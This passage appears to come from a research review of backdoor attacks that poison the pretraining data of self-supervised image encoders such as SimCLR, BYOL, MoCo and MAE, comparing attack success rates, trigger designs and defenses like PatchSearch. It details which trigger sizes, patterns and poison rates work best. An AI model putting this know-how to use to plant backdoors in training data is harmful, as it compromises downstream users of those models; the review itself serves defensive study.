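| Patch | ImageNet-100 | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| Frequency | CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| Frequency | CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| Frequency | ImageNet-100 | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |
| Frequency, clean encoder | CIFAR-10 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| Frequency, clean encoder | CIFAR-100 | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
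| Frequency, clean encoder | ImageNet-100 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

Li and colleagues count all test images in the attack success rate, including those of the target category, so even a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

The frequency trigger worked on all three methods, so a strong backdoor doesn't require one-sided pairs. Negatives did not reliably protect SimCLR. It had the highest ASR in two of the five attacks, the lowest in two others, and the second-highest in the fifth. With the patch, ranking the three methods by ASR gives opposite orders on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10.

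The two non-contrastive methods also differ from each other. On CIFAR-100, SimSiam's ASR is almost 42 points higher than BYOL's, with SimCLR in between. Feature quality is unlikely to explain these gaps, because the three poisoned encoders' accuracies on ordinary images are within six points of each other on every dataset with the frequency trigger.

### How much of this is chance

Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times, but their tables give only the averages. Several other results suggest that the spread between runs is large.

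The results for the patch attack changed most between the two versions of the paper. In the 2022 preprint, the attack had almost no effect on any method, with ASRs of 10.5% to 11.2% on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% to 1.3% on ImageNet-100. In the 2023 version, its ASRs on CIFAR-10 were 33% to 53%. The results for the frequency trigger are the same in both versions. Implementation details can evidently determine whether a patch works, so modest differences between methods in a single implementation are weak evidence that one method is more vulnerable than another.

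Training length also affects ASR. On CIFAR-10, BYOL's ASR was 61.9% after 500 epochs, compared with 85.3% for SimCLR. After 600 to 1,000 epochs, BYOL's ASR mostly stayed above 80% and SimCLR's above 75%. The gap between them in the main table may therefore reflect when training stopped.

Another experiment varied how the attacker chooses which pictures of the target category to poison: at random, by taking the most typical ones (those closest to the category's center in feature space), or by dividing the category into clusters and taking one picture from each to spread the choice across it.

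| Dataset | Pictures poisoned | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Most typical | 57.1% | 47.4% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Spread over the category | 31.2% | 52.6% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Most typical | 78.1% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Spread over the category | 54.6% | 64.7% | 53.9% |

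BYOL has the lowest ASR of the three when the attacker picks at random and the highest when the attacker spreads the choice. This is weak evidence that the selection method matters, because the selections on CIFAR-100 must largely overlap. The dataset has 600 pictures per class, counting the test images, and a poison rate of 1% requires 500. Any two selections therefore share at least 400 pictures, and if the team chose only from the 500 training images, all three selections were identical.

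Even so, BYOL's results on CIFAR-100 span 22 points and SimSiam's span 30. Unless this experiment used a lower poison rate than the stated 1%, most of that range probably comes from variation between training runs. In that case, a 20-point gap between two methods on CIFAR-100 may not reflect any real difference between them.

The order of vulnerability changed again in later tests. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports that CTRL had little success in one setting, with ASRs of 1.1% on MoCo v2, 4.7% on BYOL and 0.1% on both SimSiam and SimCLR. Training there probably included blur, which Li and colleagues left out. However, all three methods that Li and colleagues tested were highly vulnerable to a trigger optimized in advance. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) reports ASRs of 91.3% for SimCLR, 94.8% for BYOL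 and 84.6% for SimSiam.

### Adding MoCo

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) ran the frequency attack on SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, again with a 1% poison rate. Including MoCo, a second contrastive method, makes it easier to tell whether negatives matter or SimCLR is a special case. All three methods had the same learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and number of epochs, so they were better matched than in the first comparison.

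| Dataset | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.1% | 88.8% | 82.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | 42.4% | 48.1% | 45.1% |

SimCLR and MoCo score above BYOL on both CIFAR datasets, and all three are within six points of each other on ImageNet-100. If negatives protected an encoder, SimCLR and MoCo should score below BYOL. These results are the opposite of what Saha and colleagues found with patches.

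Results for individual methods also differed considerably between the two studies. BYOL's ASR on CIFAR-100 was 42.3% in the first study and 82.5% in the second. According to its parameter list, the second study used a trigger twice as strong in training images. This could explain some of the increase, but BYOL's ASR on CIFAR-10 barely changed.

The team also tested the trigger on classifiers whose task differed from the pretraining data. They pretrained on one CIFAR dataset, trained the classifier on the other, and compared accuracy on ordinary and triggered images. After pretraining on CIFAR-10, the trigger reduced accuracy most for SimCLR, by 26.2 points, compared with 23.6 for MoCo and 23.4 for BYOL. After pretraining on CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy least for SimCLR, by 35.2 points, compared with 41.4 for MoCo and 44.3 for BYOL.

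### The entanglement argument

In the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues attribute the backdoor to what they call entanglement. Training gives the trigger and the target category similar features, so adding the trigger to a picture of anything else moves its features toward that category's. They support this explanation with a short derivation.

Let $f(x)$ be the features of a picture $x$, scaled to length 1, and let $f(r)$ be the features of the trigger $r$ alone. Adding the trigger to the picture gives $x \oplus r$. The derivation assumes that the encoder mixes the two:

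$$f(x \oplus r) = (1-\alpha)\, f(x) + \alpha\, f(r)$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the result comes from the trigger.

Now take a poisoned picture from the target category. Its two views contain the picture content $x$ and $x^+$ and the trigger $r$ and $r^+$. Training makes the two views similar, which means raising their dot product. Inserting the mixture gives

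$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)\cdot f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)\cdot f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big]$$

The first term compares the picture content with itself, the second compares the trigger with itself, and the bracket compares the picture content with the trigger. The bracket grows only if the target category and the trigger acquire similar features.

The next step is to assume that training has succeeded, so that the whole expression is at least $1-\epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$. The first two terms can contribute at most $(1-\alpha)^2$ and $\alpha^2$. The last term must supply the rest:

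$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)\cdot f(r^+) + f(r)\cdot f(x^+)\big] \;\geq\; (1-\epsilon) - (1-\alpha)^2 - \alpha^2 = 2\alpha(1-\alpha) - \epsilon$$

If the trigger looks the same in both views and the two products in the bracket are equal, dividing by $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ gives

$$f(x)\cdot f(r) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

At test time, the attacker adds the trigger to a picture $\tilde{x}$ from another category. Its similarity to a clean picture $x$ of the target category is

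$$f(\tilde{x} \oplus r)\cdot f(x) = (1-\alpha)\, f(\tilde{x})\cdot f(x) + \alpha\, f(r)\cdot f(x)$$

Here the derivation uses an assumption called uniformity. It supposes that the encoder spreads pictures evenly over all directions, so the features of two different pictures have a dot product of zero on average. The first term then disappears, and the average similarity satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde{x} \oplus r)\cdot f(x)\big] \;\geq\; \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

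For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound takes these values:

| $\alpha$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on similarity | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

The bound peaks near $\alpha = 0.78$. A very weak trigger adds too little to shift a test picture's representation. A very strong one makes the two views match almost perfectly by itself, so training does little to link the trigger to the picture's content.

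### Do the assumptions hold?

The methods differ most obviously on the uniformity assumption. The negatives in SimCLR and MoCo spread the features out. BYOL and SimSiam only prevent complete collapse, which doesn't guarantee that the average dot product between features is zero.

That doesn't invalidate the argument for BYOL and SimSiam, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If different pictures have an average similarity of $c$, the bound rises by $(1-\alpha)c$. A positive $c$ brings the triggered picture closer to the target category and every other category alike, so it doesn't make the classifier more likely to choose the target.

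In contrastive methods, two different poisoned pictures are also negatives of each other. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, each must have a dot product of at least 0.8 with the trigger's features. Their dot product with each other must then be at least $2 \times 0.8^2 - 1 = 0.28$, while uniformity would put it at zero on average. The contrastive loss works against this similarity, but the derivation has no term for that effect, so it can't predict whether SimCLR or BYOL should be more vulnerable.

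The mixing formula is a more serious weakness. A weighted average of two different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1. If the picture and trigger have unrelated features and $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixture has length 0.71, and two identical views have a dot product of only 0.5. In the derivation, this product can reach 1 only if the picture and trigger features are the same. But SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam rescale every vector to length 1 before comparing it, so two views with the same content and trigger match perfectly even if the picture and trigger features are unrelated.

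Most of the entanglement in the derivation therefore comes from leaving out this rescaling. The formula can illustrate how a trigger might become linked to a category, but it doesn't prove that matching views creates the link, so the evidence for entanglement has to come from measurements.

### The measured rise and fall

Li and colleagues measured entanglement directly on CIFAR-10. They added the trigger to 1,000 test pictures, found the 100 nearest neighbors of each among augmented clean pictures, and calculated the share of neighbors that belonged to the target category. As they strengthened the trigger, this share rose from 0 to 100% and then gradually fell back to 0. The ASR followed the same pattern but began to fall later. They attribute the delay to the classifier continuing to choose the target category until the triggered pictures have moved some distance away from it.

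This agrees with the shape of the bound but is weak evidence for the derivation, because the team varied the strength of the pattern and did not measure $\alpha$. Also, the similarity can stay high even when its lower bound falls.

The follow-up study by Li and colleagues found the same rise and fall in ASR with SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo as the trigger became stronger, so the pattern doesn't depend on a loss that enforces uniformity. In a network trained with labels, the ASR rose to about 100% and stayed there, however strong the trigger became. The labels link the trigger directly to its class. Without labels, the attack needs both the shared trigger, which ties the poisoned pictures to one another, and their content, which ties them to the target category.

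The team ran the same test with square patches on CIFAR-10, varying their width. These are the ASRs:

| Patch width in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

SimCLR is the most vulnerable of the three methods to a patch of 5 pixels but practically immune to one of 10 pixels. The attack seems to work over a different range of trigger strengths for each method. A comparison at a single strength can therefore test one method near its peak vulnerability and another past it, which may partly explain why the order changes so often between experiments.

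MoCo behaves more like BYOL here than like SimCLR, even though it uses the same type of loss as SimCLR. MoCo and BYOL both use a slowly updated second network, which might contribute to the similarity, but one experiment isn't enough to establish that.

The exact figures may be unreliable. Elsewhere in the same study, a patch of 5 pixels has ASRs of 33.2% on SimCLR, 49.2% on BYOL and 53.1% on MoCo, which reverses the order of SimCLR and MoCo. The study describes the patch as sitting in a fixed corner in one passage and as placed at random in another, which may explain the difference. MoCo's ASR of 53.1% and accuracy of 80.6% are also identical to SimSiam's in the 2023 version of the CTRL paper, so one of the two entries may be mislabeled.

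### Why negatives don't scatter the triggered pictures

In the follow-up study, Li and colleagues tested more directly whether negatives keep triggered pictures apart. They measured the average distance between pictures within each class in a poisoned SimCLR encoder, treating triggered pictures as a separate class. The contrastive loss had not spread out the triggered pictures, which formed by far the tightest group. On a scale where their average distance is 0, the tightest clean class was at 0.56.

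A rough calculation suggests why. In a batch of 512 images with 1% poison, a poisoned view has 1,022 negatives, and about ten of them carry the trigger. The loss pushes the view away from each negative with a weight proportional to $\exp(\text{similarity}/\tau)$. Suppose triggered views have a similarity of 1 with one another and 0 with everything else. At the team's temperature of $\tau = 0.5$, each triggered negative counts about 7.4 times as much as a clean one, so the ten together make up about 7% of the total push. The other 93% pushes the view away from clean images, and the view can move away from those while still clustering with other triggered images.

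The result depends strongly on the temperature. At $\tau = 0.2$, the same ten negatives would make up about 60% of the push. Negatives might therefore offer some protection at low temperatures, which could help reconcile these results with MoCo v2's lower vulnerability in Saha and colleagues' tests. The follow-up study's comparison of SimCLR and MoCo doesn't test this, because both were trained at a temperature of 0.5. MoCo's queue of 65,536 keys held far more triggered keys than a SimCLR batch, but they still made up about 1% of the queue.

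Changing the batch size is another way to vary the number of negatives. In the CTRL paper, raising it from 128 to 512 generally increased the ASR. Li and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger for SimCLR because a larger batch gives it more negatives as well as more matching pairs. If so, negatives help the attack. But larger batches also raised accuracy on ordinary images, and BYOL and SimSiam, which have no negatives, also tended to have higher ASRs at 512, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the negatives.

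### Training dynamics

In the follow-up study, Li and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how the backdoor develops during training, so they recorded the average loss on poisoned and on clean images throughout pretraining. In networks trained with labels, the loss on poisoned images dropped to nearly zero within the first few epochs, because a trigger is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a real category. In SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo, it fell gradually, at about the same pace as the loss on clean images. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the loss was slightly lower on poisoned images than on clean ones, but it still fell at a similar pace.

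A defender therefore can't easily find the poison by looking for images that the network learns unusually fast. One such defense, which sets aside the most suspicious 1% of images, caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in training with labels but only 2.4% in pretraining without labels.

These measurements differ between training with and without labels, but hardly differ among the three methods. The same is true of entanglement. For clean pictures of the target category, the team counted how many of the nearest neighbors were poisoned. In all three methods, poisoned pictures were much more common among these neighbors than pictures from any other category. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, they made up about 31% of the neighbors, roughly as many as clean pictures of the target category. The negatives in SimCLR and MoCo don't noticeably change the course of training or the arrangement of the features.

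### Does fine-tuning remove the backdoor?

All the results so far come from frozen encoders. The CTRL paper also reports results for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 when the user fine-tunes the whole network on clean labeled images. In this table, "strength" refers to the strength of the trigger in the test images.

| Trigger strength at test time | Training on clean labels | Accuracy on ordinary images | ASR |
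|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Classifier only | 80.6% | 67.3% |
| 50 | Whole network | 84.4% | 65.1% |
| 100 | Classifier only | 81.1% | 86.3% |
| 100 | Whole network | 84.5% | 71.7% |

Fine-tuning lowered the ASR by about a sixth with the stronger trigger and barely changed it with the weaker one. Tejankar and colleagues saw a much larger effect for MoCo v3 on a ViT, where fine-tuning removed 60% of the false positives. The two experiments differ in network, data and trigger, so there is no standard correction for fine-tuning to apply to other results.

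This matters for MAE because Saha and colleagues tested it only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would have to remove about four fifths of the successful attacks to bring an ASR like MoCo v2's 9.3% down to MAE's 1.7%, which is more than it removed in either of these experiments.

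## Attacks designed for masked-image pretraining, 2022–2023

MAE averaged only 82 false positives in the test by Saha and colleagues. This could mean that masked-image pretraining resists poisoning, or that the attack used the wrong trigger, because a single small square may not suit a method that hides three quarters of every image. Shen, He and colleagues (2022) looked for a more effective trigger in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, whose abstract reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.89% on CIFAR-10 from poisoned pretraining data.

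That result depends on pasting nine large squares onto each poisoned picture. With one square, the ASR on the same dataset was less than three points higher than a clean encoder's.

### Three points of attack

The abstract reports two other CIFAR-10 figures, for attackers with different capabilities. The 99.62% figure is for an attacker who adds triggered images with false labels to the final classifier's training data, and the 96.48% figure is for one who modifies a trained encoder's weights and republishes it. Only the 98.89% figure is for an attacker who alters unlabeled pretraining images, as in the experiments of Saha and colleagues.

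Poisoning the classifier's labeled data was by far the easiest attack. Fifty poisoned images, 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, gave an ASR of 89.4% with a trigger 5 pixels wide on a 224 × 224 image. Shen and colleagues used linear probes throughout, so MAE's features must already contain enough information about the tiny square for a linear classifier to detect it. The false labels then link the square to the target category. Poisoned pretraining data have no labels, so pretraining has to create that link.

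### One trigger and nine

For the pretraining attack, the team trained two masked-image models from scratch, MAE and CAE (context autoencoder), both with a ViT-B and patches of 16 × 16 pixels. CAE hides 50% of the patches, compared with 75% for MAE, and predicts discrete codes, as BEiT does. Both models trained on ImageNet20, a set of 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, MAE for 200 epochs and CAE for 100.

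The target category was airplanes. The team poisoned 4.5% of the dataset, or about 90% of the airplane pictures, since each class makes up 5% of the data. The trigger was one of Saha and colleagues' colored squares, 50 pixels wide. The team compared the usual attack, which puts one square at a random place, with its own version, which puts nine identical squares on each poisoned picture. Nine squares cover 45% of the image if they don't overlap.

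The table lists ASRs for the clean encoder first, then the poisoned one. All test images were enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Encoder | Test dataset | One trigger, clean → poisoned | Nine triggers, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | CIFAR-10 | 50.2% → 53.0% | 57.0% → 98.9% |
| MAE | STL-10 | 15.1% → 28.9% | 17.5% → 97.7% |
| MAE | ImageNet20 | 9.9% → 21.4% | 8.1% → 61.0% |
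| MAE | CIFAR-100 | 4.3% → 19.8% | 1.8% → 19.4% |
| CAE | CIFAR-10 | 28.3% → 26.6% | 34.5% → 52.0% |
| CAE | STL-10 | 11.7% → 12.5% | 12.5% → 15.7% |
| CAE | CIFAR-100 | 6.1% → 8.6% | 9.0% → 14.1% |

MAE can therefore acquire a strong backdoor from poisoned pretraining data. The STL-10 result is better evidence for this than the CIFAR-10 result in the abstract. On CIFAR-10, the classifier labeled 57% of the triggered images as airplanes even with a clean MAE encoder. On STL-10, the clean rate was 17.5%, and poisoning raised it by 80 percentage points.

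The nine squares gave no advantage on CIFAR-100. That dataset has no airplane class, so the attack must have had a different target there than on the other datasets, which makes the result hard to interpret.

CAE was much less vulnerable. Nine squares raised its ASR by 17 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3 on STL-10, and a single square had almost no effect. The evidence that masked-image models can be backdoored is therefore strong for MAE but weak for CAE.

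In Saha and colleagues' test, fine-tuning MAE might have removed a backdoor. Shen and colleagues didn't fine-tune the encoder, and the ordinary one-square trigger was still weak, adding 3 points on CIFAR-10, 14 on STL-10 and 12 on ImageNet20. A backdoor can therefore be weak on MAE even without fine-tuning. Poor features might explain Shen and colleagues' result, since their encoders had only about 26,000 pretraining pictures. A clean MAE reached 69% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88% for the public MAE model pretrained on the full ImageNet.

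Small differences in these results mean little. The paper lists two accuracies for the clean MAE encoder on STL-10, 62.8% and 65.6%, so results could apparently shift by a few points between runs. An increase of three points on CIFAR-10 is within that range.

Shen and colleagues define the ASR on images with the trigger but don't state whether these carried one square or nine. The clean baselines for nine squares are identical to those for one square in the center on all three datasets where the paper reports both, so the team either used the same test images for both attacks or used one baseline twice. If the test images for the nine-square attack carried nine squares, a stronger trigger at test time could explain part of its success, and the baseline might be too low.

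### Number, size, place and pattern

Shen and colleagues then varied the trigger in their attack on MAE. Three squares were enough for an ASR of 96.0% on CIFAR-10. With nine squares, the ASR on STL-10 was 95.8% at a poison rate of 1.5%, or about 390 pictures, which is fewer than the main experiment used.

The position of a single square hardly affected the ASR. On STL-10, the ASR was 28.9% with the square at a random position, 26.9% with it placed on the main object by an object detector, and 26.7% with it in the center of the image.

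Larger squares worked much better. On STL-10, nine squares 50 pixels wide gave 97.7%, compared with 25.6% for nine squares 30 pixels wide. The nine small squares did no better than one large square, although together they cover three times its area.

The pattern of the square had the most erratic effect. The team tested a plain white square and three colored ones from Saha and colleagues (numbers 10, 12 and 14). Each cell again gives the ASR for the clean encoder, then the poisoned one.

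| Pattern | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13.4% → 7.2% | 34.8% → 26.5% | 6.3% → 1.9% |
| Colored, no. 10 | 17.5% → 97.7% | 57.0% → 98.9% | 8.1% → 61.0% |
| Colored, no. 12 | 16.3% → 98.1% | 53.8% → 62.0% | 6.6% → 70.8% |
| Colored, no. 14 | 19.1% → 62.7% | 57.6% → 0.0% | 8.0% → 0.0% |

The 98.89% in the abstract is the result for the best of four patterns on CIFAR-10. Pattern 12 raised the attack success rate by only eight points on that dataset, and the white square lowered it on every dataset.

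Pattern 14 is the strangest case because poisoning had opposite effects on the two datasets. It reduced the share of triggered images classified as airplanes from 58% to zero on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 19% to 63% on STL-10. Since both shares moved far from their baselines, the poison evidently changed the features of triggered images, but those features did not reliably end up near the airplanes. Shen and colleagues leave the reason for the differences between patterns to future work.

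Nine squares also make the poisoned images easy to detect. Anyone who looks at the images can see the squares. The images also stood out under spectral signatures, a defense that searches a dataset for outliers in feature space, with an average outlier score of 7.5, compared with 4.3 for clean images.

### Does masking hide the trigger?

Shen and colleagues attribute the weakness of a single trigger to masking. MAE hides most of the image, so it may hide the trigger too. Pasting several copies of the trigger gets around this.

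MAE hides 147 of an image's 196 patches, so about 4 of the 16 patches that a 50-pixel square usually touches remain visible on average. This assumes that the random crop before masking has neither removed the trigger nor changed its size. The probability that all 16 are hidden is then

$$\prod_{i=0}^{15} \frac{147-i}{196-i} \approx 0.008$$

Over 200 epochs, masking would hide a poisoned image's whole trigger only once or twice, and at least three trigger patches would be visible in about 81% of the epochs. Complete masking of the trigger therefore can't explain why a single square is so weak.

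Cropping complicates the analysis but doesn't make the idea correct. A crop may remove the square trigger, but two-view methods also use random crops, and the attack works on those methods. If a small crop contains the trigger, resizing the crop to 224 × 224 pixels enlarges the trigger so that it touches more patches.

It is more plausible that MAE may often receive too little of the trigger to recognize it, even when some of it remains visible. Many of the 16 patches contain only an edge of the square. Usually just four lie completely inside it, and all four are hidden in about 31% of the passes.

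Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, provide some evidence on how much of a trigger must be visible for a backdoor to work. Using encoders that already had a backdoor, they covered more and more patches of a triggered test image in random order and tracked how its features changed. The features barely changed at first, because the encoder's attention was almost entirely on the trigger. Once almost half of the trigger was covered, it stopped working, and the features jumped toward those of an ordinary image.

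The threshold that Huang and colleagues found, with half of the trigger patches visible, applies to encoders that have finished learning the trigger. It may not apply during MAE pretraining, because a network that trains on fragments from the beginning could learn to recognize them. If it did apply, MAE would rarely meet it, since the probability that at least 8 of 16 trigger patches are visible is about 2%. At test time, MAE receives the complete image, including the whole trigger.

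CAE provides a rough test of the weaker version because it hides only half of the patches, which should leave about 8 of the 16 trigger patches visible, twice as many as in MAE. The attack should therefore be stronger on CAE, but it was weaker on every dataset where the team tested both models. This doesn't support the idea, but doesn't refute it either, because CAE also differs from MAE in training length, learning rate and prediction target.

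Shen and colleagues also tested masking in an attack that tampers with the weights of a released MAE encoder. On STL-10, the ASR was 99.2% with masking switched off during the attack and 0.0% with it switched on, but accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 94.6% to 47.0%. The attack adjusts the weights by comparing patch features from the altered encoder with those from the original, and Shen and colleagues believe that random masking misaligned the two sets of patches and distorted the features. If so, masking disrupted the attacker's procedure, and the result is not evidence that masking protects against poisoned pretraining data by hiding the trigger.

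### What the reconstruction loss rewards

The other explanation is that MAE resists the attack because its loss doesn't pull two views of an image together. This was Saha and colleagues' first guess. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* similarly suggests that training encoders to give different versions of an image the same features may itself make them vulnerable.

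With a two-view loss, the encoder can match two views of a poisoned airplane picture using only the trigger square, so the square can determine the whole feature vector. MAE's loss scores pixels patch by patch and has no term that rewards representing the whole image with a feature shared by other triggered images. The encoder must store enough about a visible piece of the square to help the decoder fill in the hidden pieces, but it can do this without changing how it represents the airplane.

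The loss does give MAE a smaller, indirect reason to link the trigger with the target category. For a squared error, the best possible prediction of a hidden patch $x_p$ is its average value given the visible patches $x_V$:

$$\hat{x}_p = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x_p \mid x_V\,]$$

The square appears only on airplane pictures, so a network can lower its loss by treating a visible piece of it as a hint that the hidden patches contain sky or a fuselage. With one square, about 45 of the 49 visible patches show only the photograph, so the airplane is easy to recognize without the trigger. With nine squares that don't overlap, the trigger touches about 144 of the 196 patches and leaves only about 13 of the visible ones untouched, so the trigger becomes a much more useful hint.

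Repeating the square also increases its direct weight in the loss. One square makes up about 5% of the pixels that MAE has to reconstruct, and nine make up about 45%, so training pushes the encoder much harder to represent the pattern well. With nine squares, the pattern is also present in most patches, so any summary of the whole image will contain it.

The reconstruction loss therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor. It suggests that a small trigger will produce a weak backdoor, and that a trigger filling much of the picture will produce a stronger one. It also allows for failures like pattern 14, because an encoder may represent a trigger prominently, and so move all triggered images to a similar place in feature space, without that place being near the target category. This reasoning rests on the formula alone, since nobody has measured how much a visible trigger changes MAE's predictions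 for the rest of a poisoned image.

### Large, repeated and image-wide triggers

More copies of a trigger should make the attack work better under either explanation. If masking protects MAE, more copies help by leaving more pieces of the trigger visible, and if the objective protects it, they help by taking up more of the loss. Shen and colleagues' main result therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

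An image-wide trigger is present in every patch, so masking can't hide it, and it affects the reconstruction of the whole picture. In *An Empirical Study of Backdoor Attacks on Masked Autoencoders*, Zhuang, Xia and Li (2023) poisoned MAE's pretraining data with several common triggers and tested the encoder on later tasks. They report in the abstract that the encoder was easier to attack with image-wide triggers than with local ones, and that the size of a trigger patch and how strongly a trigger was blended into the image made a large difference. The abstract gives no figures, so it indicates which triggers worked better but not how vulnerable MAE was.

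The effect of blending strength slightly favors the explanation based on the loss. Masking hides faint and strong patterns equally often, but ignoring a pattern blended in at a tenth of full strength adds only about a hundredth as much squared error as ignoring it at full strength. The loss therefore does little to make MAE learn a faint trigger. But the strength of an image-wide trigger also strongly affected SimCLR and BYOL in Li and colleagues' experiments, even though those methods don't reconstruct pixels.

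The table compares what one would expect in each case with the results.

| Change | If masking protects MAE | If the reconstruction loss protects MAE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine squares of 50 pixels instead of one | Stronger attack | Stronger attack | Much stronger on three of four datasets |
| Nine squares of 30 pixels instead of one of 50 | Stronger attack | Stronger attack | About the same on STL-10 |
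| Image-wide trigger instead of a local one | Stronger attack | Stronger attack | Stronger, according to Zhuang and colleagues |
| Half the patches hidden instead of three quarters | Stronger attack | No clear change | Weaker in CAE, which differs in other ways too |
| Another color pattern of the same size | Little change | Possible change | ASR between 0% and 98.9% on CIFAR-10 |

The results for small squares fit neither explanation well. Nine 30-pixel squares touch about 70 patches, of which about 18 should be visible, more than four times as many as with one 50-pixel square. They also account for three times as much of the loss, but the attack was no stronger. The size of each square seems to matter in a way that neither explanation covers, perhaps because a larger square shows more of its pattern within a patch and its immediate neighbors.

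On balance, the loss is the better explanation, mainly because masking rarely hides the whole trigger and the pattern matters a lot. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from single runs with one target category and one small dataset.

A direct test would vary only the share of hidden patches, with the same MAE and trigger. Another would change the masking so that the patches with the trigger always stay visible. If masking protects MAE, a single square should then produce a strong backdoor. If the loss protects it, the backdoor should stay weak or become weaker, because the decoder would no longer have to reconstruct any of the trigger.

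### Masked autoencoders in later work

Few studies of backdoors in image encoders revisited poisoned masked-image pretraining between 2024 and 2026. No published experiment appears to have poisoned the pretraining data of SimMIM, BEiT or a masked autoencoder for video and measured the resulting backdoor. CAE is the closest relative of BEiT for which such a result exists.

New attacks have mostly targeted methods that compare views. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self supervised Learning* (2025) aims to improve on earlier attacks against BYOL and SimSiam. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) tests several poisoning attacks under uniform conditions on encoders such as MoCo v2 and BYOL, but includes no masked-image model. In its tests on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poison rate, Saha and colleagues' attack had an ASR of about 13% on MoCo v2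 and 39% on BYOL.

MAE appears in this literature mainly as a defense. *Mask and Restore* (2023) uses it to find possible triggers in test images and restore clean versions, so that a backdoored classifier gives the correct label. The method is designed for triggers that cover a small area. It also relies on an MAE that has not learned the trigger, because one pretrained on poisoned images might redraw the trigger instead of removing it.

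*DEFUSE* (2026) describes a limit of another defense, which reconstructs an image from the suspect encoder's features and extra information from a masked autoencoder. When the trigger on small images of traffic signs was only 4 pixels wide, the masked autoencoder supplied so much of the image that the reconstruction hardly depended on the suspect encoder. The attack still succeeded 96% of the time, but the detector's AUC (50% is chance, 100% is perfect) fell to 82.4%. These results concern the use of a masked autoencoder to detect another encoder's backdoor and don't measure how easily a masked autoencoder acquires a backdoor itself.

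### The missing two-view baseline

Shen and colleagues conclude that the number and pattern of triggers affect masked-image models differently from contrastive ones. However, they did not pretrain a contrastive encoder on ImageNet20. They relied instead on earlier results from Saha and colleagues, who used other data, a ResNet-18 and a lower poison rate, so nine squares might have raised the ASR of a contrastive encoder just as much.

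The closest available comparison is an experiment by Tejankar and colleagues with MoCo v3, a contrastive method, on the same architecture, ViT-B. They pasted five squares instead of one on each poisoned training image, covering about a quarter of it. On ImageNet-100, with a poison rate of 0.5% and a linear probe, average false positives rose from 1,709 to 1,997, or from 34.5% to 40.3% ASR. For MAE on ImageNet20, going from one square to nine raised the ASR from 21.4% to 61.0%.

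Repetition seems to help the attacker much more against MAE than against MoCo v3, which would make sense if a single square is already nearly enough for a two-view method to learn the backdoor. But the two experiments used different datasets and numbers of squares, and they poisoned different shares of the target class, about half for MoCo v3 and about 90% for MAE. They therefore can't show whether MAE with nine squares is more or less vulnerable than MoCo v3 would be under the same attack.

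## MoCo v3 and MAE compared on one architecture, 2023

A two-view method is still more vulnerable than MAE when both use the same network and are fine-tuned, but the gap is smaller. Tejankar and colleagues tested MoCo v3 and MAE this way with a ViT-B on ImageNet-100, at a poison rate of 0.5%. MoCo v3 had about seven times as many false positives (FP) as MAE. Among published tests comparing a two-view method with a masked-image method, this is the closest to a matched comparison, though the team fine-tuned MAE for three times as long.

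The comparison is a small part of a paper mainly about PatchSearch, a defense that finds poisoned images and removes them before training. The team wanted to know whether MAE's resistance is a good reason to prefer it to a defended MoCo v3. They were not trying to isolate the effect of the pretraining objective, which explains some of the gaps in the design.

### How much fine-tuning removes

MoCo v3 adapts MoCo to Vision Transformers. It replaces the queue with negatives from a large batch, as in SimCLR. It also adds a predictor like BYOL's but remains a contrastive method.

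The team used Saha and colleagues' attack with the same triggers, placing the trigger on half of the target category's training pictures. The table shows the results for poisoned encoders. The team reported an attack success rate (ASR) only for the linear probe; the other rates are calculated from the false positives.

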